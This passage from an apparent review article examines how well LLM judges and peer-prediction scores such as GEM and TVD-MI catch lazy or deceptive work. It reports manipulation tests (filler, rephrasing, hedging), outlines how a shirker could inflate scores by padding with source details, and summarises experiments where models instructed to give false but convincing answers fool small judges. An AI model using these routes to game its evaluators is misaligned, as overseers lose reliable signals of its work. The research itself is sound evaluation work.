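A method that gave every review a 5 would pass every test of this kind. Passing is therefore good evidence only if the method's scores also change when content is removed.

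### Filler and polish

In 2024, Xu and colleagues altered the ICLR 2023 reviews from their deletion tests in three ways. The first added the same meaningless sentences to every review, section by section. The other two used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, respectively, to rephrase each review with the aim of keeping its meaning. The table gives the change in each average score as a standardized mean difference (d). The last column shows the GEM results when Llama 3.2 replaces GPT-4o in GEM's rewriting step.

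| Manipulation | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S | GEM, rewriting by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filler | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.14 |
| Rephrasing by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| Rephrasing by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.12 |

All twelve changes are statistically significant. The judge's grades rose every time, while GEM and GEM-S fell slightly when GPT-4o did the rewriting. (In theory, filler that is the same in every review leaves the information unchanged, so the small falls are errors too, but they don't reward the writer.)

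The judge's increases are small. If grades follow bell curves, a d of 0.19 means that a polished review outscores an unpolished one about 55 percent of the time. A review with filler outscores one without it about 53 percent of the time. If an editor investigated the 5 percent of reviews with the lowest grades, adding filler would cut a typical reviewer's risk of being investigated from 5 percent to about 4 percent, and having GPT-4o polish the review would cut it to about 3.3 percent.

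Padding may sway people more than it sways the language model judge. In the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, padded reviews won 64 percent of comparisons. That corresponds to a d of about 0.5, nearly five times the effect of filler on the judge. The comparison is rough because the padding mostly repeated the reviews' own content instead of adding meaningless sentences.

Rephrasing had a larger effect on Yelp restaurant reviews, perhaps because customers write less carefully than academics and leave more to polish. The judge's grades rose by 0.45 when Llama 3.1 did the rephrasing and by 0.30 when GPT-4o did it. GEM and GEM-S scores stayed within about 0.02 of their original values.

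In the last column of the table, where Llama 3.2 did the rewriting, filler raised GEM by at least as much as it had raised the judge's grades, and it raised GEM-S by 0.11. The Llama model presumably kept some of the filler as if it were a judgment about the paper. GEM's resistance to padding therefore depends partly on how well a language model cleans up the text, which the data-processing inequality doesn't guarantee.

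### Thirty tests with newer judges

The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues uses six manipulations. Two are the fixed filler and the rephrasing described earlier. The other four rewrite the text to make its claims hedged, more emphatic, more favourable or more critical, without changing its structure or topics. Not every manipulation suits every dataset (a news summary, for example, has no opinion to shift), which leaves 30 tests. A method fails a test if its average score rises significantly. The table counts the failures.

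| Manipulation | Tests | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GEM | TVD-MI | Statement-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filler | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rephrasing | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedging | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| More emphasis | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| More favourable | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
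| More critical | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total failures | 30 | 26 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A method whose scores never truly changed would still fail about one of the 30 tests by chance. The judges failed 18 to 26, far more than that.

Plain filler rarely raises the grades given by the three stronger judges. On the student reviews from one class, it lowered the grades from Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.28 and those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.77.

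Hedging and emphasis both raised the judges' grades in nearly every test. Because they change the tone in opposite directions, a preference for confidence or for caution can't explain both results. Both changes involved rewriting the whole text, which probably made the prose smoother regardless of tone. If so, many of these tests measure the same effect of rephrasing, and the totals exaggerate how many separate weaknesses the judges have.

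Tone does seem to matter in some cases, though. On the medical answers, hedging raised the grades from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, but rephrasing didn't. It is debatable whether the models were wrong to reward hedging, since a medical answer that admits uncertainty may be a better answer. Similarly, a student's review may be more useful after a chatbot has made its sentences clearer. A teacher who grades writing might want to reward both changes, but someone trying to catch shirkers would not, because neither change shows whether the writer did the work.

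The increases vary a lot between judges. GPT-4o-mini's grades rose the most, especially when the reviews were made more favourable, which raised them by 1.09 to 1.74 standard deviations. At the top of that range, a rewritten review would outscore an original one about 89 percent of the time. On the student reviews from several classes, the same change had no effect on GPT-5-mini's grades and slightly lowered those from both Claude models.

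Even a moderate increase in the grade can outweigh the penalty for missing content. On the ICLR 2026 reviews, Claude Haiku 4.5's grades dropped by 0.27 when filler replaced half of the sentences, but rose by 0.59 when hedging was added throughout. If the two effects are additive, a reviewer could do half the work, have a chatbot add hedging to the result, and get a higher grade than the full review would.

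### Why GEM rose on conference reviews

Five of GEM's seven failures were on the ICLR 2026 reviews, where every manipulation except fixed filler raised the GEM score. The other two failures, on student reviews, are not much more than chance would produce.

Xu and colleagues discuss only GEM's failure on the rephrasing test, which it had passed in 2024. They suggest that the new manipulation was stronger, because the 2024 instructions mainly asked for better language, while the 2026 instructions also let the model reorganize the review, though not add facts or change the reviewer's stance. A reorganized review may be easier to match with a peer's. They also note that the increase was only 0.07 for GEM, compared with 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.17 for GPT-5-mini.

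Better organization could explain the other four failures too. GEM rose both when the reviews became more favourable and when they became more critical, and those two changes probably didn't both bring the reviewers' opinions closer to their peers'. But hedging and a more favourable tone each raised GEM by 0.13, nearly twice as much as rephrasing did, so better organization may not be the only cause.

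The difference may also come from the rewriting model, which was GPT-4o for the main results in 2024 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2026. The Llama results show that changing this model alone can turn a small fall into a rise. Repeating the 2026 tests with GPT-4o as the rewriter would help separate the two explanations.

Under either explanation, the increases are estimation errors, because the manipulating model had access only to the review. They show that the 2ε allowance in the proofs matters in practice.

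### Resistance or insensitivity

TVD-MI's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because TVD-MI also missed 15 of the 37 degradations, including two of the three opinion flips. More than half of the 30 manipulations change a text's tone or stance, and a score that misses reversed verdicts can be expected to miss hedged ones too.

TVD-MI is also noisy. On the ICLR 2026 reviews, the 95 percent confidence intervals for its changes are mostly between ±0.13 and ±0.16, so an increase as small as GEM's 0.07 would have counted as a pass. But increases as large as the judges' biggest ones would still have been detectable.

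This objection applies much less to the statement-level score. It missed only 3 degradations, none of them an opinion flip. Its confidence intervals under manipulation are mostly between ±0.06 and ±0.10, about as narrow as GEM's, so the tests had a fair chance of detecting a failure. The score fell by 0.19 when the ICLR reviews were hedged, which seems reasonable because a hedged review reveals less about what the reviewer thinks.

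The most informative comparison uses Claude Haiku 4.5 in both methods. As a judge, it failed 20 of the 30 tests, but the statement-level score failed none when the same model answered its questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the mutual-information design and not just from the model.

The comparison rules out the model as the explanation, but the scoring method differs from direct grading in two ways. The model answers a narrow question about one claim at a time instead of grading the whole text, and the score then subtracts support for unrelated claims. The narrow question probably accounts for most of the resistance to tone, because a review that says the result was already known supports that claim whether its wording is timid or emphatic. If so, a plain checklist of the peer's claims would resist changes of tone about as well without the subtraction. The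 subtraction is meant to cancel generic filler, which the stronger judges mostly resist already.

The study doesn't test the statement-level score without the unrelated reports, a control that would settle this. The result matters in practice because an editor handling only one paper may have no suitable unrelated reviews.

### Odd formatting on Reddit summaries

Robertson and Koyejo altered AI-written summaries of 200 Reddit posts by changing the letter case, inserting tags, appending a constant string of characters, or adding short markers at regular intervals. These changes introduced artificial patterns without making the summaries more persuasive or changing their meaning. The researchers wanted to see whether each method could still separate faithful work from lazy or deceptive work. The table gives each method's AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

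| Change | TVD-MI | GPPM | Judge with the post | Judge without the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.638 | 0.655 | – |
| Letter case | 0.707 | 0.562 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
| Tags | 0.745 | 0.575 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| Constant padding | 0.759 | 0.602 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| Regular markers | 0.714 | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

Robertson and Koyejo emphasize that TVD-MI stayed above 0.70 under every change while the judges fell to near-random performance. TVD-MI was the best method throughout, so someone choosing among these methods for this task should prefer it. But scoring highest throughout does not by itself mean that it resists the changes better.

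The judge with access to the post scored 0.655 before any of the changes. Across the four changes it lost 0.043 on average, compared with 0.041 for TVD-MI. It lost less than TVD-MI under three of the changes and improved slightly under one of those, the inserted tags. Only the regular markers lowered its score substantially.

The judge without the post had an effect size of d = 0.05 on the unaltered summaries, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the manipulation can't explain its AUC of about 0.5 afterwards.

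Cohen's d fell by an average of 1.48 for TVD-MI, compared with 0.77 for the source-informed judge. But TVD-MI started much higher (7.23 against 2.70), so its proportional loss was smaller, about 20 percent compared with 29 percent. Which method looks more robust depends largely on the choice of statistic.

These results would also look different under the 2026 study's pass rule, which fails a method if its average score goes up. TVD-MI's average rose under all four changes, by 0.03 to 0.11 on its raw scale, although the smallest increase isn't significant. The source-informed judge's average fell or stayed the same. TVD-MI's average probably rose because similar markings on two summaries make the model more likely to answer that they share a source. That would raise the scores of faithful and lazy summaries alike, making them harder to tell apart.

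### Length, confidence and citations

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) lists earlier experiments in which language model judges preferred longer answers, eloquent but less accurate answers, and answers with attractive formatting or signs of authority.

Some judges no longer prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three, labelled Pro, Llama and Flash, preferred the longer answer, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. Claude leaned toward the shorter answer (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was cut off and the longer one was complete, all five usually chose the complete one, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00.

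This agrees fairly well with the results on reviews, where filler raised GPT-4o's grades only slightly and sometimes lowered the Claude judges' grades. Evaluators worried about padding should therefore test the judge they use, as *Judging the Judges* recommends, because a length correction that helps one judge could make another worse.

Confident tone and citations are harder to study with peer reviews, because a confident review may also be right. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) avoids this problem by using questions with known answers, so a judge that prefers the wrong answer has clearly made a mistake. Its tests add fabricated citations and scholarly jargon to a wrong answer, or format the wrong answer professionally and leave the right one as plain text.

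Rubrics are a common remedy, but a system can game them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists rubrics as a way to reduce the reward for a confident tone, and warns that a system graded on whether it provides citations might add fake ones. It suggests hiding the detailed criteria from whoever is being graded. A conference could hardly hide them for long, since reviewers need to know what a good review contains.

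A rubric doesn't always stop a language model from rewarding empty text, even when nobody is trying to exploit the rubric. The GPT-4o judge from 2024 had a rubric, and meaningless sentences still raised its grades.

Narrower questions may work better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which checklists of yes-or-no questions raised agreement. Higher agreement doesn't show that checklists resist padding, but they are worth testing given how the statement-level score, which also relies on yes-or-no questions, performed under manipulation.

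More reasoning may reduce the problem, but it doesn't remove it either. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) argues for judges that reason explicitly, and its robustness tests include answers lengthened with relevant but redundant sentences. But GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI designed to reason before answering, failed 19 of the 30 tests by Xu and colleagues.

Another option is to tell the judge about its biases. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* compares warning the judge in advance with having the judge or a separate trained critic look for bias in the first verdict, after which the judge evaluates again. Simple warnings are already common. Robertson and Koyejo told their judge in the prompt not to let length influence the evaluation, but without the source it still couldn't distinguish good Reddit summaries from bad ones.

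When researchers test many remedies at once, some reported improvements may also be due to chance. *Judging the Judges* made 20 comparisons between a judge with a remedy and the same judge without it. Five showed significant gains on MT-Bench, a standard set of questions for testing chatbots, but only two remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The same strategy produced both, adding 11.5 percentage points for Claude and 7.5 for Flash. Both gains are in overall performance, and a judge could improve overall while still favoring polished prose just as much.

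Newer judges seem harder to sway. GPT-5-mini failed 19 tests where GPT-4o-mini failed 26, and praise swayed it much less. All four judges in that study are weaker than the best current models, which might fail even fewer tests. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant of the four, still failed more than half of the tests.

A panel of different judges might average out some individual biases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites evidence that juries of smaller models from several companies can reduce bias, but also that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Hedging raised the grades from all four judges in all five tests, so a panel of those four would also have failed.

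### Padding with details from the source

Every manipulation so far alters a finished text. The data-processing inequality does not protect against a shirker who goes back to the source for details that peers are likely to mention. Doing so might take less effort than evaluating the work.

Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they did not test such attacks, which could "increase measured overlap while degrading human-perceived quality". TVD-MI can't exceed 1, which limits how much a shirker could gain, but they note that a shirker could still outrank honest workers. They expect a defence to need task-specific constraints, a more discerning critic or separate quality checks.

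The statement-level score seems particularly vulnerable to padding. Suppose a peer's review makes ten claims. A careful reviewer supports four of them and none of the claims from an unrelated review, for a score of 0.4. A shirker gives a chatbot the abstract and submits thirty complaints tailored to it. Six of them match the peer's claims, and the list also supports one of ten unrelated claims, so the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Complaints that match neither review don't lower the score, however foolish they are.

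GEM should give less credit for copied facts, because its rewriting step removes the paper's topic, methods and findings. It would still credit judgments that the shirker copied or guessed. GEM-S discounts only what is in the synopsis, so a shirker could still earn credit by copying material from elsewhere in the paper. Under TVD-MI, a shirker would gain little by adding text to reviews of conference papers, because naming the topic is usually enough for a high score.

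The closest thing to a test is the 2024 comparison in which several large models outscored the average human on GEM. Xu and colleagues suspected this was partly because the models copied from the papers. The models weren't set up to match anyone else's text, so a writer who tried to could presumably score higher.

Direct grading may be no safer than peer comparison. The 2024 rubric gives a review credit for covering all the major aspects of a paper and citing specific examples from it, and a long list of details from the paper appears to do both. A source-informed judge could notice that the details support no conclusion, but neither group's manipulation tests check whether it does.

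The same gap affects the perfect records in the 30 tests. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed their manipulations in advance, while a model trained to maximize a score may discover tricks nobody anticipated. They recommend tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score without adding relevant information. For the overlap attack, the adversary would also need access to the source, and people would have to judge whether the added details were useful.

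## Experiments with models told to shirk or deceive

Some researchers have a language model do the whole task from the beginning, with instructions to do it well, lazily or dishonestly. This is usually closer to real shirking than deleting half of a careful piece of work. The researchers then know which outputs should score badly without anyone grading them. However, they know only what the model was told to do, and its output may be better or worse than the instructions suggest.

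### Thirty workers on ten datasets

Robertson and Koyejo had GPT-4o-mini play about 30 workers on each of ten datasets. Two datasets cover German-to-English translation, seven cover summarization, and one consists of reviews of ICLR 2023 papers. The workers fall into four groups.

| Group | Counted as | Example for news summaries | Example for reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Good faith | Cover all the important points | Take detailed, accurate notes |
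| Restyled | Good faith | Write poetically | Dwell on the paper's weaknesses |
| Strategic | Problematic | Hint at hidden agendas that the article doesn't mention | Misrepresent the paper's method |
| Low-effort | Problematic | Write three bullet points of at most five words | Take notes that would fit any machine-learning paper |

For the reviews, the model took notes according to its instructions and then expanded them into a full review using a fixed template. A lazy review therefore has the same headings as a careful one, which makes the test realistic. Some of the lazy news summaries are much easier to catch. The three-bullet version averages 15 words, compared with 106 for a faithful summary, so it could be detected by word count alone.

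Some of the labels are debatable. A reviewer who keeps making unfair comparisons with other papers counts as good faith, but one who judges a paper mainly by its benchmark results counts as problematic. Only one of the five low-effort translators was told to be lazy. The others were told to exaggerate, understate, be sarcastic or use words a child could understand.

Robertson and Koyejo registered their hypotheses before the study, predicting that every information-based score would separate good-faith from problematic workers with a d above 0.5, and that TVD-MI would do so most reliably. They report departing from the plan by expanding the study from three datasets to ten, merging the four groups into two, and adding an analysis of individual items using AUC.

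More datasets make the evidence stronger, but merging the low-effort and deceptive groups makes it less useful for detecting shirked work. Only 5 of the 13 problematic reviewers and 5 of the 15 problematic news summarizers are low-effort, so the main results mostly concern deception. A method could do well on the merged group while missing most of the low-effort ones. Robertson and Koyejo decided on the merger during exploratory analysis, but the effects on summaries look too large for that choice to have created them.

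### Good faith against bad

The table gives the difference between good-faith and problematic workers as Cohen's d. The second column shows how many times longer the source is than the output.

| Dataset | Compression | TVD-MI | Judge with the source | Judge without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14 (news translation) | 1.1 | 3.32 | 2.53 | 0.24 |
| Opus Books (literary translation) | 1.3 | 3.08 | 3.50 | −0.62 |
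| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 4.8 | 6.14 | 2.70 | 0.54 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 6.7 | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 |
| Multi-News (groups of news articles) | 9.0 | 6.55 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| BillSum (US bills) | 9.3 | 5.91 | 4.23 | 0.16 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 13.8 | 5.87 | 3.55 | 0.72 |
| Reddit TIFU (Reddit posts) | 16.1 | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.05 |
| XSum (very short news summaries) | 18.5 | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 |
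| ICLR (peer reviews) | 20.2 | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 |

TVD-MI passes the registered threshold of 0.5 on all ten datasets, and the source-informed judge passes it on nine. The judge without the source passes it on only four, although the paper's text says six, and its effect size is negative on three. Access to the source therefore makes a large difference to the judge. (As with the Reddit result discussed earlier, these effect sizes come from scores averaged over many pairings, so they greatly overstate how well one comparison would work.)

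The source-informed judge has a larger effect size than TVD-MI on PubMed and Opus Books, although the confidence intervals overlap. When Robertson and Koyejo repeated the test on parts of these two datasets with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the judge's effect size was again larger on both. It was 9.68 on PubMed, compared with 6.71 for TVD-MI, and 4.74 on Opus Books, compared with 1.85.

The repeat covers only the two datasets where the judge was already ahead, so we can't tell from it whether a better model would also put the judge ahead on the others. But changing the model raised the judge's effect size on both datasets, while TVD-MI's barely changed on PubMed and fell on Opus Books. The Opus Books sample had only 30 passages, so that fall may be due to chance. Both models date from 2024, and a current judge would probably be better at checking an output against its source.

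The repeat also included a much simpler method, which converts each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and measures how similar the lists are. Its effect size was about the same as that of TVD-MI with Llama on Opus Books (2.23) and about half as large on PubMed (3.28). So for translation, it isn't clear that asking a model about a common source improves on a basic measure of similarity.

In *Measuring Information Step-by-Step*, a talk about this research, Robertson (2026) calls TVD-MI "competitive" with a pairwise judge that uses references, and presents the approach as a complement to existing evaluation methods. That seems to describe the results more fairly than the paper's claim that such scores detect manipulation "where judges fail".

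### Why sorting pairs suits TVD-MI

The AUC analysis uses pairs of outputs on the same item and excludes the restyled workers. Some pairs come from two faithful workers, while others come from one faithful and one problematic worker. A good method should give the first kind higher scores. TVD-MI has a mean AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.66 for the source-informed judge, and has the higher AUC on every dataset except Opus Books.

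The task suits TVD-MI because TVD-MI already involves judging whether two outputs come from the same source. When a judge decides that output A is better than output B, that doesn't show whether both are good. Robertson and Koyejo therefore scored the pairs using each output's average win rate.

The description suggests that a pair's score is the average of its two win rates. If so, the pair results understate how well the judge distinguishes individual outputs, because every bad pair contains a faithful worker whose high win rate partly offsets the other worker's low one. If win rates follow bell curves, a judge that separates faithful from problematic outputs with an AUC of 0.76 would reach only 0.69 on pairs. By the same calculation, the judge's 0.66 on pairs would correspond to about 0.72 on individual outputs.

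However, the judge also had an advantage, because each win rate used comparisons with nearly 30 other workers while TVD-MI used only the pair. The gap between 0.73 and 0.66 is therefore weak evidence of which method would be better at finding one shirker. An editor using TVD-MI on two reviews would also have to work out which one caused a low score.

On peer reviews, no method does much better than guessing. TVD-MI has an AUC of 0.544, the source-informed judge has 0.483, and GPPM has 0.417, which is reliably worse than guessing.

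One likely reason is that the faithful group for this dataset includes the real human reviews as well as three kinds of AI review. Half of the possible faithful pairs therefore combine a human review with an AI one, compared with a quarter of the pairs containing a problematic worker. If GPT-4o-mini's reviews resemble each other more than they resemble a person's, the human reviews would lower the scores of the faithful pairs, which should score highest.

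### The low-effort workers on their own

A separate effect size or AUC for the low-effort workers can't be calculated from the published results. The closest substitute is the average scores of a few individual workers on two datasets. On news summaries, TVD-MI scored the low-effort worker far below the faithful one, as the first section showed, but the scores for conference reviews are very different.

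| Kind of review | TVD-MI | Judge with the paper | Judge without the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.901 | 0.698 | 0.909 |
| Low effort | 0.894 | 0.539 | 0.777 |
| Altered results | 0.893 | 0.565 | 0.750 |
| Misrepresented method | 0.758 | 0.615 | 0.913 |
| Human | 0.818 | 0.436 | 0.383 |

TVD-MI's scores for the low-effort and faithful reviews differ by only 0.007, whereas it scores the review that misrepresents the method 0.143 below the faithful one. Both judges give the low-effort review a visibly lower score than the faithful one. The paper doesn't report the spread of the scores, so we can't calculate how reliable these differences are.

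This fits how TVD-MI works. The low-effort reviewer's two or three sentences of notes per section were more than enough to identify the paper, while the reviewer who misrepresented the method made the paper harder to recognize. So on conference reviews, TVD-MI seems to detect reviews that misrepresent the paper but not low-effort reviews that still identify it.

TVD-MI also gives the human reviews a lower score than the low-effort AI reviews. Nearly all the peers in this experiment are copies of one model, so the human reviews differ from most of the others. At a conference where most reviewers used the same chatbot, a careful human reviewer could likewise score below those who let the chatbot do the work.

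### When judges prefer the wrong output

In the table, the judge without the paper gave the faithful review 0.909 and the low-effort one 0.777, so it ranked those two correctly. Robertson and Koyejo interpret this judge's effect size of −1.69 as a preference for lazy and deceptive reviews, but the scores suggest a different explanation.

Win rates average about one half across all the workers, so many of the reviews missing from the table must have scored much lower. These are most likely the restyled reviews, which make up 12 of the 16 good-faith reviewers. Some of them focus too much on notation, demand unreasonable extensions of the project, or criticize the writing more than the research. An editor might well agree with a judge that gave those reviews low grades. If so, much of the negative effect size comes from how the researchers labelled the workers.

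The judge without the paper failed more clearly on the review that misrepresented the method. It scored that review 0.913, slightly above the faithful review, because it could not check the description against the real method. With the paper, the judge scored it 0.615, below the faithful review's 0.698.

In the most striking inversion, the judge scored news summaries that hint at an invented conspiracy above the human reference summaries. It gave the conspiracy summaries 0.703 with the article and 0.777 without it, and the human summaries 0.234 and 0.117. Robertson and Koyejo treat the human summaries as the standard of quality, so this looks like a very bad result.

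But the human summaries average 43 words, less than half the length of GPT-4o-mini's faithful ones, and the judge is instructed to consider depth and level of detail. A reader who wanted a detailed summary might also prefer the longer ones. Both versions of the judge still ranked the faithful AI summary above the conspiratorial one, by 0.173 with the article and 0.055 without it.

TVD-MI didn't do much better on this example. It scored the conspiracy summaries 0.623, the human summaries 0.636 and the faithful summaries 0.702. A summary with a few sinister hints still contains most of the article's facts, so a score based on shared information has little to penalize.

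### Is compression the problem?

Robertson and Koyejo found that detection was best at moderate compression. A curve that rises and then falls fits the effect sizes much better than a straight line. For TVD-MI, the curve explains about 67 percent of the variation between datasets, compared with about 5 percent for the straight line, and it peaks where the source is about 11 times as long as the output.

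They suggest that translators have so little freedom that faithful and problematic translations are too similar to tell apart easily. At the other extreme, they think reviews discard so much of the source that noise hides the differences between workers.

The curve is weak evidence for this, because it has only ten points and each kind of task covers a different range of compression. The two lowest points are both translation, and the highest is peer review. Across the seven summarization datasets, TVD-MI's effect size shows no clear decline as compression rises from 4.8 to 18.5. The source is 18.5 times as long as the output on XSum and 20.2 times as long on peer reviews, a small difference that can hardly explain the drop in effect size from 6.69 to 1.82.

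The task is a more plausible cause. A summary mostly restates the source, so a lazy one leaves out facts that its peers include. A review adds opinions, and two careful reviewers may disagree about them. Noise also doesn't seem to be the main problem for TVD-MI on reviews, since faithful, low-effort and altered-results reviews all score around 0.9, which leaves little room to separate them.

So an editor shouldn't assume that TVD-MI will work on reviews just because it works on summaries. The curve also doesn't show that longer reviews would make shirkers easier to catch.

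### Human, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reviews

An earlier experiment compared reviewers of different ability instead of giving a model different instructions. Lu and colleagues replaced human reviews from ICLR 2020, before reviewers had chatbots, with reviews that GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 wrote from the paper. They scored each review against another human review of the same paper, using either GPPM or GSPPM, the version of GPPM that conditions on the paper's abstract.

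With both versions, the human reviews scored highest on average, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's. The table shows how often a human review would outscore its AI replacement. These percentages are calculated from the published means and standard deviations, assuming the differences follow a bell curve.

| Score | Human beats GPT-4 | Human beats GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPPM | 56% | 70% |
| GSPPM | 64% | 74% |
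| GPPM without rewriting | 49% | 60% |
| GSPPM without rewriting | 71% | 72% |

Human reviews score significantly higher than GPT-4 reviews under GPPM in a sample of 500, but a human review would outscore a GPT-4 review only slightly more often than chance. Conditioning on the abstract helps, presumably because GPT-4's reviews repeat much of the abstract.

The last row suggests that a score can seem to detect effort when it is detecting AI prose. Without rewriting, GSPPM penalizes GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 about equally, even though their reviews differ in quality. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because both models write in a similar style, which makes their reviews worse at predicting the wording of a human review. After rewriting, GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-3.5, as it should if the score reflects content.

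Lu and colleagues assumed the order of quality and did not ask anyone to rate these reviews. That assumption was reasonable for models from 2023, but several large models outscored the average human on GEM a few months later. The original ranking is therefore mainly of historical interest. It shows that the scores separated stronger reviewers from weaker ones, but not that AI reviews generally score below human ones.

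### Judges much smaller than the model they grade

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (ICLR 2026) tests whether peer comparison works better than a judge when the judge has less knowledge than the worker it grades. Its dataset has 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, including mathematics, medicine and law. All have known answers, which the researchers used only to check the results.

In the main test, several copies of one model, the workers, answer each question. Some are told to be honest and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. Another prompt then removes any admission that an answer is false. A separate model, the predictor, scores each answer against another worker's, as GEM does but without the rewriting step. The predictor also sees three earlier questions with both workers' answers, so it can learn how each tends to respond.

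The comparison method is a judge that grades each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers tested judges and predictors with 135 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its capability) and workers with 2, 8 or 27 billion.

When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's grades were worse than random guesses at identifying honest answers. Peer prediction still worked when the workers were more than 100 times the predictor's size. It generally worked better as the size gap grew, which the researchers call inverse scaling.

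The proposed explanation is that a capable predictor can work out the answer itself, so another worker's answer doesn't help it much, whether honest or not. A weak predictor has to rely on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a false one misleads it badly, which widens the gap between their scores.

### Where the small predictor loses its advantage

A second test checks whether the scores identify correct answers. The workers are models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the table gives the correlation between each answer's score and its correctness.

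| Size of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360 million | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction is better with the three smallest models and the judge is better with the three largest. With a predictor of 3 or 7 billion parameters, wrong answers even tend to get higher scores than right ones. The largest judge also beats the best predictor. Someone with access to a judge about as capable as the worker should therefore prefer the judge for this task, at least on these results. (All the correlations are low partly because an answer can only be right or wrong.)

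The advantage of a small predictor is also less consistent than the headline result suggests. In another test, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports how often an honest worker outscored a deceptive copy of the same model. The honest worker scored higher on 72 to 80 percent of questions when the workers were at least eight times the predictor's size. But the best result, 81 percent, came from a 7-billion-parameter predictor with smaller workers, and the worst, 44 percent, from a 3-billion-parameter predictor with workers about twice its size. The particular models seem to matter as much as the difference in size.

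In this test, each question has one honest and one deceptive worker. Pointwise mutual information is symmetric, so if the score measured it exactly, comparing the two workers with each other would give them equal scores. The honest worker's lead must therefore come from some other property of the model's estimates. That property may be useful in practice, but the data-processing inequality doesn't explain the lead.

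How well peer prediction works also depends on how many of the workers are deceptive. With four workers and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the deceptive workers scored higher than the honest ones when at least two of the four were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, the honest workers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. This is discouraging for scoring reviews or essays, which are more like humanities answers than mathematical ones.

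### Training with the score

The same researchers tested whether peer prediction could make a dishonest model honest again. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they collected new answers from four copies of Llama, one of which had instructions to deceive, and scored the answers with a 135-million-parameter predictor. Finally, they trained the dishonest model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs.

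This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor was about 60 times smaller than the model it was correcting and could not have answered many of the questions itself. Training on grades from a judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The experiment restored an ability the model had recently had, which may be easier than teaching it to be more truthful than before. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that hadn't learned to deceive. Three of the four workers were honest, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would work in a mostly dishonest group.

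A model told to lie may also behave differently from one that has learned to be dishonest. The researchers therefore repeated the detection test with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like. Smaller predictors again worked better, which makes it less likely that the main result depends on the wording of the deceptive prompt.

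### What lying can tell us about shirking

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* argues that peer prediction penalizes uninformative answers as well as deceptive ones. Its proofs support this claim under their assumptions, but its experiments test false answers, wrong answers and models of different sizes. None tests a capable model that answers lazily.

A false answer can mislead the predictor and may make it less accurate than it would be with no answer, while a vague answer just doesn't help. Peer comparison should therefore penalize a convincing lie more than a lazy answer from the same model, so good results on lies may overstate how well it detects shirking. The two review scores from TVD-MI, 0.758 for a misrepresented method and 0.894 for low effort, fit this prediction. The news summaries don't, since the lazy and falsified versions score about the same.

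The poor results for small judges may not apply to shirking either. The deceptive workers were told to be extremely convincing, which is the quality most likely to fool a judge. A worker who shirks without trying to hide it should be easier to catch, as the low-effort reviews were. But the results are relevant to someone who has a powerful chatbot write a polished report from an abstract, because that report combines low effort with convincing prose.

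A model told to be lazy also doesn't save effort the way a real shirker does. One of Robertson and Koyejo's low-effort reviewers was told to base its notes on the abstract, introduction and conclusion. If the model had the whole paper in its prompt, details from other sections could still have influenced the review. The review might then contain more information than one by somebody who read only those three sections.

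Withholding the material would solve this problem. Xu and colleagues withheld it for their surface reports, and on ICLR reviews, TVD-MI failed to penalize those reports too. Its weakness on lazy conference reviews is therefore probably not just due to how Robertson and Koyejo simulated them.

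## Real workers, copied references and missing peers

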